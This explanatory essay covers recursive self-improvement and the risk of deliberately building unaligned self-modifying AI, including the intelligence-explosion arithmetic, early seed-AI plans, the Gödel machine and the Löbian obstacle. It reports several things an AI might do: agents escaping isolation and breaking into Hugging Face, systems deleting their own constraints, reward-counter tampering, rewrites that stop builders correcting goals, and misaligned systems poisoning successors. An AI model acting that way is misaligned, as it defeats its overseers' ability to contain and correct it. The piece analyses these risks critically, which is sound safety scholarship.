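# Building a self-modifying AI without alignment on purpose: who might do it and how close it is

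## What a self-modifying AI is, and what it means to build one unaligned on purpose

A self-modifying AI is one that can change its own code, training or design, or produce the system that replaces it. The worry is that someone could deliberately build one without first making its goals safe, and that it could then improve itself too quickly for anyone to notice the fault and fix it.

That worry combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that AI that works on AI might sharply accelerate progress. The second is that a system that starts with the wrong goals will probably not acquire better ones just by becoming more capable. The word "deliberately" needs some care, because hardly any of the people who work on self-improving AI want an unsafe one.

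### What the system changes

Today's most capable AI systems are built around a language model, a program that learned to produce text and code from very large amounts of both. The numbers inside the trained model, called its weights, determine how it behaves. Ordinary program code around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions. A system can change its scaffold, change its weights, or leave both alone and design a successor.

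Changing the scaffold is the mildest case. Say a coding assistant keeps skipping a project's tests. It adds a line to its own file of standing instructions, and from then on it runs them. The model itself hasn't changed, and a person can read the new line and delete it.

Changing a model's weights is a deeper kind of modification. A model can attempt a thousand school maths problems, and a training program can then shift the weights towards whatever produced the correct answers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding to training loops of this kind. The result is small changes to billions of numbers at once, which nobody can read as they would read a line of instructions.

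An AI can design a successor, for example when an engineer asks it to rewrite the code that will train the next model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests a small version of this with every release. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run faster. Claude itself doesn't change, and the result is a different system with its own weights.

Older writing on the subject did not make this division. Eliezer Yudkowsky's plans from 1999–2003 described a "seed AI", a program that would start below human level and improve itself past that level by rewriting its own source code.

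Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which each improved version of an AI helps build the next. Companies disagree about how much humans can still do in a process that counts as RSI, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). On the loosest definition, any contribution from AI to the next model counts, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the paper that this has been going on for years. Fortune (2026) describes RSI as a process with "little human intervention". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) applies the term only to a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, which Anthropic says it does not yet have. OpenAI likewise wrote in September 2026 that its agents could do research tasks that take a skilled person several days, but that this was not yet RSI. Whether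 RSI has begun therefore depends on the definition. "Full RSI", a phrase from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), is a useful name for the version with no human involvement.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic case for expecting such a process to run away comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

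1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore surpass humans at it, and could design even better machines.
3. Those machines could do the same again, and so on.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that humans need ever make, Good wrote, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is easy to leave out. Even the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on this problem, quotes the passage but stops just before the condition.

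The explosion doesn't follow from these premises, though Good thought it "unquestionably" would. A machine that can design a better one might make only a small improvement, or take a long time to do it. Good's support for assuming otherwise is a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This is a generous guess about how much more intelligence the extra money would buy. Good had been more careful three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), where he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. He guessed there that it would all happen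 in 1978.

### Why everything depends on the next doubling

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the first doubling of an AI's capability takes 12 months, and that each later doubling takes f times as long as the one before. If f is below 1, even an unlimited number of doublings would take a total of 12 / (1 − f) months. With f = 0.8, the total is 60 months.

| f | Months to 5 doublings (32-fold) | Months to 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Months to 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
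|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 54 | 59 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| 1.2 | 89 | 312 | 2,240 |

With f = 1.2 each improved version still helps to build the next, and capability still grows without limit, but progress slows for ever. The twentieth doubling arrives after nearly 190 years. All three rows describe recursive self-improvement, and only the top one describes an explosion. (Even there the arithmetic eventually breaks down, because real hardware has physical limits and f must at some point rise above 1.)

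The dispute over the intelligence explosion is about the value of f. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, makes the same general point that a feedback loop produces acceleration only if each doubling takes less time than the last, even though it needs twice as much input. Economists express this through the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times the result doubles when the total effort put into a problem doubles. If r is above 1, f is below 1.

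Published estimates of r lean towards acceleration but don't settle the matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the chance of an accelerating loop in software at roughly even. In their example of how the loop could fizzle, the first automated researchers double the performance of the next generation, which then achieves only a 1.5-fold improvement, with gains continuing to shrink. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues, who include academics and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, use the history of three subfields of AI to estimate r, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that once AI did all of the research, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling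 time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

That is an f of 0.76, but the estimate is uncertain. The 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend below r = 1, in one case down to 0.38, so the same data are compatible with a slowdown. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from bigger machines. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which could make them too low.

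Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single r hides the difference between capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research a given stock of computers yields on those tasks. In the paper's model, both must improve fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI cannot do limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computers must cover more and more work. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, where the threshold is 1 for each, and finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments use, so the 49% should not be read as the real-world probability of an explosion.

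That omission could matter a great deal, because AI researchers, human or automated, need computers to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how far extra research labour can stand in for extra computing power, and its two models give opposite answers. In the baseline model, the two substitute for each other well, and a software loop could run on a fixed stock of machines. The second model allows for experiments growing along with the largest AI models, and there substitution falls to about zero. In that case, a million automated researchers sharing the same computers would achieve little more than a thousand would. Which model is right depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what works at full scale, and nobody outside the leading companies has the data to tell.

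Training time is a further obstacle. Chan and colleagues point out that training a leading model can take three months or more. In the top row of the table, every doubling from the eighth onwards takes less time than that, so developers would have to find most of the later gains without training a new model from scratch, or make training much quicker. By 2026, companies had begun to measure how fast AI is speeding up its own development in practice.

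### Alignment, and why self-modification makes it harder

Alignment means making an AI pursue goals that its builders, or people generally, would endorse. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the AI tries to accomplish the task it has been given, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to good principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar.

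Safeguards that a developer adds to a finished product, such as a filter that blocks answers about nerve gas or a monitor that flags suspicious actions, differ from alignment because they restrain what the system does without changing what it is trying to do. MIRI argues that such constraints are nearly certain to fail against a superintelligence, because they are obstacles to its goals and it would be better at removing them than humans are at designing them. It might delete the part of its code that contains the constraint or, if something prevented that, build a new machine without it. A system that can rewrite itself or design its successor already has both options as part of its ordinary work.

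MIRI's argument is about a machine far smarter than the people containing it, and should not be applied to every chatbot with a filter. But systems well short of superintelligence have already escaped containment. In July 2026, as Chan and colleagues recount, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take cybersecurity tests in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pachocki adds that the agents violated the spirit of some boundaries from their training but respected the one against tricking people, so some of their alignment held even though containment failed.

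A self-modifying AI stays aligned only if its good goals survive every rewrite. MIRI expects almost any goal-directed system to try to keep its original goals, since a later version with different goals would not achieve the original ones. If this is right, the system would protect its goals just as carefully whether they were well or badly aligned, so much depends on the goals of the first version.

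However, an AI that wants to preserve its goal may not know how. Good's 1962 essay mentions a selfish machine that refuses to design a better one because it doesn't wish to be replaced. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, and by 1965 he was suggesting that it could do so "out of all recognition". But this doesn't solve the problem, because a machine changed that much may no longer have its original goal. An AI that trains a successor whose weights it cannot read is in much the same position as its human makers were.

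Current training methods give some reason for concern. Pachocki explains that one method, which rewards aligned behaviour during training, can fail in situations the training did not cover. Another relies on good dispositions that the model picked up from its training text. These can break down under further training, because a model that learns to achieve very hard objectives may learn to bend its aligned-seeming thoughts to fit them. Further training on hard objectives would be a large part of self-improvement. Chan and colleagues add that an already misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors.

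Even a small risk of failure at each rewrite would add up. Suppose, as an illustration, that each rewrite has a 99% chance of leaving the goals intact and that nobody repairs the damage. The chance that the goals are still intact is about 61% after 50 rewrites and about 37% after 100. Assuming no repair is pessimistic, and OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will work on alignment and that each generation will make the next one safer. But repair takes time, and acceleration leaves less of it. If each doubling leaves 80% as much time for checking as the one before (f = 0.8), the first leaves a year, the tenth about seven weeks and the twentieth about five days.

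### Three senses of "on purpose"

Someone who builds an unaligned self-modifying AI "on purpose" might be doing any of three things:

1. The builder wants harm.
2. The builder knowingly leaves alignment out.
3. The builder wants alignment but goes ahead while it is unsolved.

A builder might want to cause harm, which is probably the motive most people picture first. MIRI considers this less likely than an honest mistake, in which the designers choose motivations that look safe and turn out not to be. A malicious builder would need goal alignment without value alignment, meaning an AI that serves its maker's ends and nobody else's, because a weapon that ignores its owner is not much use. Pachocki doubts that they would get it, and expects an agent trained for nefarious acts to go beyond what its operator intended. Self-modification makes that more likely, since harmful goals also have to survive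 each rewrite.

A builder may leave alignment out without any ill will, because they think it is unnecessary or too expensive, or because they trust filters and monitors to control the AI instead. MIRI warned that economic and military competition could push designers to rely on other controls for AIs whose motivations they knew to be undesirable.

Some of the best-funded developers in the world say they are going ahead while alignment is unsolved. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", and in the same post reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki's reasons for continuing are that automating research is the only way to stay at the frontier and that the world will need powerful aligned AI to defend itself against other AI. He also believes that no laboratory has solved alignment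 well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

OpenAI could fairly object to being on this list. It has not built full RSI, it says it will slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable, and it paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Whether it belongs in the third group depends on what it would do if the next step were full RSI and alignment were still unsolved. The two-week pause is weak evidence of that, because the decision would be much bigger.

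The distinction matters because the same remedy does not work for every builder. A reliable alignment method would be enough for a builder who is only waiting for one. A builder who leaves alignment out to save time or money would use the method only if it added little time or expense. For a builder who wants to cause harm, better goal alignment would produce a weapon that follows orders more reliably.

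## 1999–2003: The first plans for self-rewriting AI, made before any theory of safe goals

Yampolskiy (2015) writes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that computer scientists have dreamed of self-improving software since the field began. Between 1998 and 2003, two people wrote down in some detail how they would build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenager when he started, planned to leave alignment out because he thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what was worth doing. He meant no harm, and he changed his mind before he had built anything. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist working in Switzerland, designed a program that could rewrite all of its own code, but only after proving that the change would help it achieve its goal. He left the choice of goal to whoever used the design.

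### A seed AI by 2010

In September 1998, at age eighteen, Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a half-finished design document, on a mailing list (Yudkowsky, 1998). It grew out of an argument with Max More, a transhumanist philosopher who had challenged the claim that human-level AI implies superhuman AI. The document was about seed AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI that would repeatedly redesign itself. Yudkowsky (1999) explained in *Re: AI* that the redesigns would continue until the AI ran out of hardware or could create nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom.

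Yudkowsky thought the closest existing program to what he had in mind was Eurisko, by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It searched for useful rules of thumb in fields from game-playing to chip design, and some of those rules were about how to find better rules. Yudkowsky wanted to add much more structure. His design broke a mind into modules called "domdules", each covering one domain, such as chess or stock prices. A domdule would represent things in its domain, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts bear on a goal, and invent designs that achieve that goal.

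The most important domdule would be the one for source code. Humans have a visual cortex for seeing pictures but nothing similar for code, so Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter placing one pixel at a time. An AI with a built-in sense for code might program much better than its general intelligence would suggest, and it could work on its own code.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set out how to get from there to the Singularity, meaning the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. In outline:

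1. Write Flare, a programming language in which programs carry notes about themselves that other programs can read and extend.
2. Write Aicore, an open-source AI framework, and give it away as a tool for making business software cheaper to write and debug. An industry would grow up around it and do most of the work.
3. Connect the copies of Aicore, so that a useful trick found in one office could spread to all the others.
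4. Combine Flare and Aicore in a self-optimising compiler, a program that can read and improve any code, including its own.
5. Use all of this to build Elisson, the seed AI itself.
6. Quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, for a couple of million dollars, and run Elisson on it.

Yudkowsky guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for three years. That would pay for one programmer on Flare and himself on Aicore. His target date was 2010, though he would have preferred 2005. Flare might have a public release within a year and Aicore a real user base after four, which left six years for everything else.

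*The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, October 1999) describes how he hoped the effort to build a seed AI would end. The AI starts on 8 January 2008, using spare computing time donated by people around the world. At 9 a.m. it begins rewriting itself wholesale. At 10 it takes control of a small nanotechnology lab in a basement, by 11 its machines are spreading through the atmosphere, and by 2 p.m. the Singularity has happened, with "no time to panic". By January 2000 he planned to use a rented computer instead of donated ones, largely because a project spread across the internet would be a tempting target for regulators.

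The *Plan* justifies its estimate of hours rather than decades by arguing that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals were, so a self-modifying AI should improve very steeply around the human level. In terms of the earlier table, f would be far below 1 there, where it mattered most. This is more an intuition than a measurement, since there is no evidence of how well Neanderthals could program. Yudkowsky himself had doubts about an earlier step. He wondered whether the connected copies of Aicore would find all the easy improvements in the first two days, after which nothing interesting would happen.

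He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology would quickly lead to a war that might kill everyone. He expected that, without special effort, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010 or sooner and AI in about 2020. He therefore believed that AI had to be made to come first, and that humanity could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

That reasoning leaves out the risk that the AI kills everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that waiting carries a 30% chance of a nanotechnological war and rushing cuts it to 20%. Counting only the risk of war, the chance of survival is 80% with rushing and 70% with waiting. If the AI also has a chance q of killing everyone, the chance of survival with rushing becomes 0.8 × (1 − q), which falls below 0.7 once q passes 12.5%. This comparison favors waiting, because it assumes that anyone who waits gets a safe AI later.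 Yudkowsky's plan needed q to be small, and he argued that it was.

### Why he thought the goals would look after themselves

Yudkowsky's main rule for builders, the "Prime Directive", was never to let arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals into the AI. He particularly opposed anything like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm humans. In *Re: AI Prime Directive*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that absolute orders would drive an AI insane, because an irrational element in its design would make it irrational in ways its builders didn't expect. In another post that week, he summarized this as "let the AI make up its own bloody mind". When a correspondent suggested rational self-interest as a starting rule, Yudkowsky rejected that too and wrote that there should be "no basic rules at all".

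One might expect a machine with no goals to do nothing. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: FAQ Additions*, told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he had a formal argument to the contrary. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Either some goal has value or none does.
2. If none does, all choices are equally good, so this possibility makes no difference to what the AI should do.
3. The AI can therefore act as if some goal, G, has value, even though it doesn't know what G is.
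4. Thinking about G is then worth doing, and so is anything else that would help with G, whatever it turns out to be.

An AI could thus run on "interim" goals until it discovered the real one.

The trick in step 2 cancels far too much. If G might be human happiness, it might also be human misery, and an AI with no other information has no reason to favour either. To choose between them, it needs a standard for what counts as evidence about value, and somebody has to build that standard in. The argument also assumes that the AI will try to work out what is worth doing, but an AI built to raise a company's share price could become extremely intelligent without ever doing so.

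Bostrom replied by asking why, if there was an objective morality for the AI to find, they shouldn't start it off with respect for human rights and let it change its goals later. Yudkowsky could accept that, but he worried about what would happen when the built-in goal and the AI's own version of it disagreed. He also proposed some precautions. The AI would know that it was fallible and that it should not harm humans, but it would treat both as reasoned advice.

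Two days later, Yudkowsky (1999) raised a better objection in *Comparative AI disasters*, which imagines two AIs that differ only in their goals. Bostrom's AI has a fixed goal from the start, to maximise joy, while Yudkowsky's has only interim goals with reasons attached. At first they make the same choices. Then each AI redesigns the part of itself that stores goals. Bostrom's AI may mistake its goal for a quirk of the old code, because no reasons are attached, and fail to copy it into the new version. In Yudkowsky's AI, the reasons are spread through the whole system, so it could rebuild the goal if it were lost.

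This is an early description of how a system can lose a goal when it rewrites itself, and the problem is real. Yudkowsky treated it as a reason not to install fixed goals, but it is at least as good a reason not to let a system rewrite itself until somebody knows how to preserve its goals.

Billy Brown, another correspondent, had suggested something similar in December 1998. His AI could write other programs but couldn't recode itself while running, and it would stop when its task was finished. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that watching and improving itself was too central to useful intelligence to remove, and that Eurisko without it "would collapse in a heap". He ended by asking whether Brown really trusted humans more than AIs. Yudkowsky could name only three people he might trust, including himself, and he would trust an AI over any of them, so in his view tying an AI to human goals would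 make it worse.

### The turn to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Its mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky almost immediately dropped the open-source industry from the plan. He now thought a private team might build the seed AI in three stages, with fewer resources.

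In *Re: Goals*, posted in September 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) accepted that programmers could give an AI default goals to use if there turned out to be no "meaning of life" for it to discover. His main reason for confidence in this was that his own goals worked the same way, which is weak support for a claim about a machine nobody had built. Still, the position was a large step away from "no basic rules at all".

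*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a book-length treatment of Friendly AI, meaning AI that benefits humans, doesn't harm them, and continues to do so however much it improves itself. Yudkowsky argued that a design could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, since it would outgrow both. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

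Yudkowsky still didn't want a fixed list of rules. The AI would treat its description of Friendliness as a fallible attempt to capture what its programmers meant, and would correct the description as it learned more. Ideally it would do the friendly thing "even if all programmers get the Friendly action wrong". This property would be valuable but is very hard to test, because if the AI disagreed with all its programmers, they would struggle to tell whether it had found their mistake or made one of its own.

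Writing the book did not slow him down. The institute began developing Flare that July. In August, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Milestones for GISAI* that he knew how to do many things that should be enough for a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's intelligence climbs without stopping until it is well past the human level, with little further human input. He said the builders should finish Friendliness before the takeoff began or, failing that, give the AI a goal of keeping its own ascent under control. In February 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80% of the work of building a seed AI would be on general intelligence, 10% on self-improvement and 10% on Friendliness, up from none earlier.

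The more important change came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls looking back at his 1997 proposals and realising that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, the risk he had been willing to tolerate would have killed him. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed, and had claimed to account for the risk of a fundamental mistake. Even in 2001, after noticing the problem of Friendly AI, he had not stopped. He puts this down partly to status, because people in his field thought much less of anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code", and partly to never having felt that the future could really go wrong. His new rule was not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe.

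Yudkowsky refuses to say that he almost destroyed the world, which he thinks would be too prideful. He also refuses the excuse that he had no code to run, though it has more merit than he allows, since nothing he had designed was close to working. His change of mind was also less complete than the essay might suggest. He no longer planned to build an AI first and understand it later, but he still meant to build one. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, yet that April it was still looking for bright programmers, and it kept its mission of creating a self-improving AI until 2007.

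Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would be unlikely to win the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner, which is a good reason not to race but doesn't stop the people who are racing anyway.

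### Hibbard on who would own the machine

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the institute had misjudged who would decide an AI's goals. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) singled out two claims in *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be completely unworkable. He had also thought them unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well.

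Hibbard answered that the researchers would not get to choose. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments, not on researchers' desktop machines. Corporations would make their AIs value profit, and governments would make theirs value political and military power. He argued that only a strong public movement could change this, by pushing for regulation and for an agency to monitor AI development.

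He also complained that the institute's guidelines left programmers to decide what words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" meant, so a wealthy owner could define them to suit itself. The full definition of Friendliness didn't help, because an AI could apply it only after studying most of humanity in great detail, which would take a superintelligence. Until then, programmers would again have to decide what should guide the AI.

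Hibbard was right about ownership. The companies now working towards self-improving AI resemble what he described far more than they resemble two programmers living on $100,000. He also accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process, and the *Plan* partly supports this charge. It proposed evading any regulations that passed, moving the project to Australia or China if necessary, and perhaps going underground.

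But regulation is only part of an answer, because an agency can order a company to give its AI safe goals only if somebody knows how to do that and how to check. The institute pressed Hibbard on this point by asking him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. When a defender of the guidelines replied that they were about minds that derive their own values, Hibbard answered that values can be derived only from other values. The 1999 argument about G had failed for the same reason.

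### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's design, also from 2003, is an answer to a question that Yudkowsky's plans had left open: how can a program rewrite itself without making itself worse? He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself. It works like this:

1. The program starts with some ordinary method of acting in its world, which may be a poor one.
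2. It also holds a set of axioms, formal statements that describe its hardware, the cost of each operation, its own starting code and whatever its builders know about its surroundings. They include a utility function, a formula that scores possible futures. Typically the score is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
3. While the program acts, another part of it, the proof searcher, combines the axioms into theorems. Its six basic instructions can produce only valid theorems, so nobody has to check the proofs afterwards.
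4. The searcher puts forward a replacement program and looks for a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than carrying on as before.
5. If it finds the proof, the machine switches. Otherwise the old program stays.

The replacement can change anything, including the proof searcher. "Carrying on as before" includes continuing to search, so the machine won't accept a small gain if waiting would bring a larger one.

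In a toy example, a machine has a million steps of computing time and earns one point for each medical scan it checks. Its current routine takes 100 steps per scan, so it would earn 10,000 points without any change. The searcher then finds a routine that takes 50 steps per scan. Installing it takes 10,000 steps and overwrites the searcher, so the machine can't improve any further. If it switches now, it would earn 990,000 / 50 = 19,800 points.

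That is almost twice 10,000, but the machine also has to prove that switching now is better than waiting for another proof. Suppose the axioms imply that no routine can take fewer than 40 steps per scan, and that the searcher can't finish another proof for at least 400,000 steps. Ignoring the time spent on searching, waiting could bring at most 4,000 points from the old routine and 590,000 / 40 = 14,750 from a 40-step routine, or 18,750 in all. Switching now is better, so the machine rewrites itself. If the next proof might come after only 200,000 steps, waiting could bring as much as 21,750 points, so this proof would fail and the machine would keep the old routine.

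The proof works whatever the machine earns points for, even if it earns one for each medical record it destroys. The machine could rewrite the scoring formula too, but only after proving that the change would score better by the present formula, so the design preserves a bad goal just as well as a good one. If the axioms cover the builders as well, a rewrite that stops them from correcting the goal might also meet the proof requirement, which would be very useful to a builder who wants to cause harm.

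A badly worded goal would be enough to cause trouble. For example, if the machine's score comes from a counter, a rewrite that makes the machine tamper with the counter raises its expected score, and the proof of that is valid.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, partly because finding proofs takes so long. With six instructions to choose from at each step, there are about 8 × 10³⁸ sequences of 50 instructions, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 10²² years. Schmidhuber's searcher would be more efficient than trying every sequence, but a proof about everything a machine will do for the rest of its life is likely to need far more than 50 instructions.

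Better theorem provers would help with the search but would not supply the axioms, which have to describe the machine's surroundings precisely enough to prove things about the future. Nobody knows how to write such a description of a hospital or a stock market, and if the description is wrong, the proofs don't guarantee anything.

Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would also have to pass up some real improvements because it couldn't prove their value. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. In practice, programmers usually learn that a change is good by trying it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, replaces the proofs with tests.

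### Trusting a successor's proofs

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 creates a further obstacle for rewrites that replace the proof searcher itself. Let T be the machine's axioms and rules of proof. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for a statement P that T can already prove. If T could prove this for every P, it could prove everything, including 0 = 1.

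To see why this matters, suppose that a machine is considering a cleverer successor. The successor will open a certain valve only after proving, in T, that opening it is safe. The machine would like to approve the successor in advance, with an argument like this:

1. If the successor opens the valve, then T proves that opening it is safe.
2. If T proves that opening it is safe, then opening it is safe.
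3. So if the successor opens the valve, opening it is safe.

The machine can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. But Löb's theorem prevents it from establishing line 2 unless T already proves that the valve is safe to open. In that case the machine would have to find the proof itself, and do the same for every other action the successor might choose, so there would be little point in building a cleverer successor.

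One way round this is to give the successor weaker axioms. A machine that has T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can approve only a successor with even weaker axioms. To rewrite itself 100 times this way, a machine must start with a stack of 100 such assumptions, and it loses one with each rewrite.

Self-improvement is still possible. The 50-step routine is unaffected, because the machine can prove directly what the routine will do. Human programmers improve software all the time without having proved that their own reasoning is sound. But the machine loses certainty, which was the reason for insisting on proofs. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute later named this problem the Löbian obstacle. It suggests that Yudkowsky was too optimistic in 2004, when he still thought that keeping a well-specified goal fixed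 in a self-modifying system was relatively straightforward in theory.

### What was missing

Yudkowsky was very far from a working seed AI. When he published the *Plan*, he had not finished designing Flare, and he apologised for "aggravated vaporware". In the first milestone he listed in August 2001, the parts of the AI would work in isolation. Next, the parts would produce a single thought that the programmers had scripted in advance. Later, the AI would form the concept of "three billiard balls" for itself, and he guessed that someone could teach it noughts and crosses at about that stage.

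Programmers would write almost all of the structure by hand. Hibbard objected to this too, arguing that learning from experience and rewards is fundamental to intelligence and that reasoning grows out of it. The language models that now write code learned to do so from enormous amounts of text and then from rewards, so he was right about what was missing. By 2001 Yudkowsky had a detailed account of how a Friendly AI should behave, but he had no tested way to put such goals into a machine or to check that they were still there after a rewrite.

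Schmidhuber had a precise rule for when a machine should rewrite itself, but he had no usable axioms for the real world and no fast enough way to find the proofs it required. If the axioms were right, the rule would also preserve the machine's goal, but he didn't explain which goals would be safe to preserve. One of his examples is a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour, searches for hidden fuel depots, and earns reward in proportion to how long it survives, with a utility function that ignores people who might need the petrol.

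## 2008–2013: The claim that capability research is winning a race against safety research

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, wrote that AI safety research was in a race against AI capability research. In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, a chapter of an e-book, he said capability research was winning and "pulling ahead", and that humanity would lose if capability research won. He admitted he was oversimplifying. The chapter is the first clear statement of a claim that people still argue about in 2026.

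His remedy was "differential intellectual progress", which means putting progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it. For AI, this meant that safety work should outpace capability work so that the first superhuman AI would be safe, since he thought there might be no second chance.

The order matters because a Friendly AI needs both a way to build general AI and a theory of Friendliness, while an unfriendly AI needs only the first, according to the Alignment Forum's *differential intellectual progress* page. Suppose capability needs 40 more years of work and safety needs 50. A discovery that saves five years on both still leaves safety arriving ten years after capability. Someone has to speed up safety alone or slow capability down to change which comes first.

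Muehlhauser also gave examples of what safety researchers should be working on. One was the Löbian obstacle, and the others were about the goals themselves:

- An AI may revise its picture of the world in a way that leaves its goal undefined. Imagine that a chemist in 1780 had told a machine to keep as much caloric as possible in a house, caloric being the fluid that heat was then supposed to consist of. What should the machine do when it learns that there is no such fluid?
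- Nobody knew how to turn what people want into a goal for a machine, and the existing methods of learning preferences were too weak. One alternative was to let people reason about their own preferences for a very long time, perhaps as simulations of their brains on a computer. But the research needed for that might first make it possible to build a dangerous AI modelled on the brain.
- Philosophers might not settle what is valuable before AI arrives, so the AI would have to act sensibly while uncertain about it. Nick Bostrom had suggested an imaginary parliament, in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right.

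### How much evidence there was

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), an exchange with the AI researcher Pei Wang, Muehlhauser supported the claim by saying that almost all resources for research aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in nearly every field, were going to capability. He gave no figures.

Most of what we know about the safety side comes from the Singularity Institute itself. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute was "too small to carry out all the needed research". Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) described it as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Yet Yudkowsky was busy with books on rationality and would return to Friendly AI research after finishing them. The first item in the research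 strategy was to clarify the open problems. With another $500,000 in donations, the institute would hire two more full-time researchers.

"Only" was a little strong, because Muehlhauser's own chapter also recommended donating to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which did similar research. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that one of his designs was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything Muehlhauser's institute had made public, though it needed far too much computing power to build. And an organisation asking for donations has a reason to describe its subject as neglected. Still, the imbalance is hard to doubt, because AI was already a large academic and commercial field and only a handful of people worked on Friendly AI.

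However, an imbalance in effort doesn't show which field is winning, because one may need much less work than the other. Suppose that safety research needs 200 person-years of work and has ten people, while capability research needs 500,000 person-years and has 10,000 people. Safety research would finish in 20 years and capability research in 50, so safety would be winning with a thousandth of the staff. Nobody in 2012 had a good estimate of either total.

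The economist Robin Hanson began informally asking AI researchers that year about progress in their own subfields. AI Impacts reports that most said their subfield had come less than a tenth of the way to human-level intelligence, and only one had seen progress speed up. The sample was small, but it suggests that capability research was ahead of safety research but still at an early stage.

### How far off the forecasts put it

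The FAQ from MIRI, as the institute is now called, collects many of the forecasts circulating at the time, which don't all predict the same event.

| Source of the forecast | Event | Date or chance |
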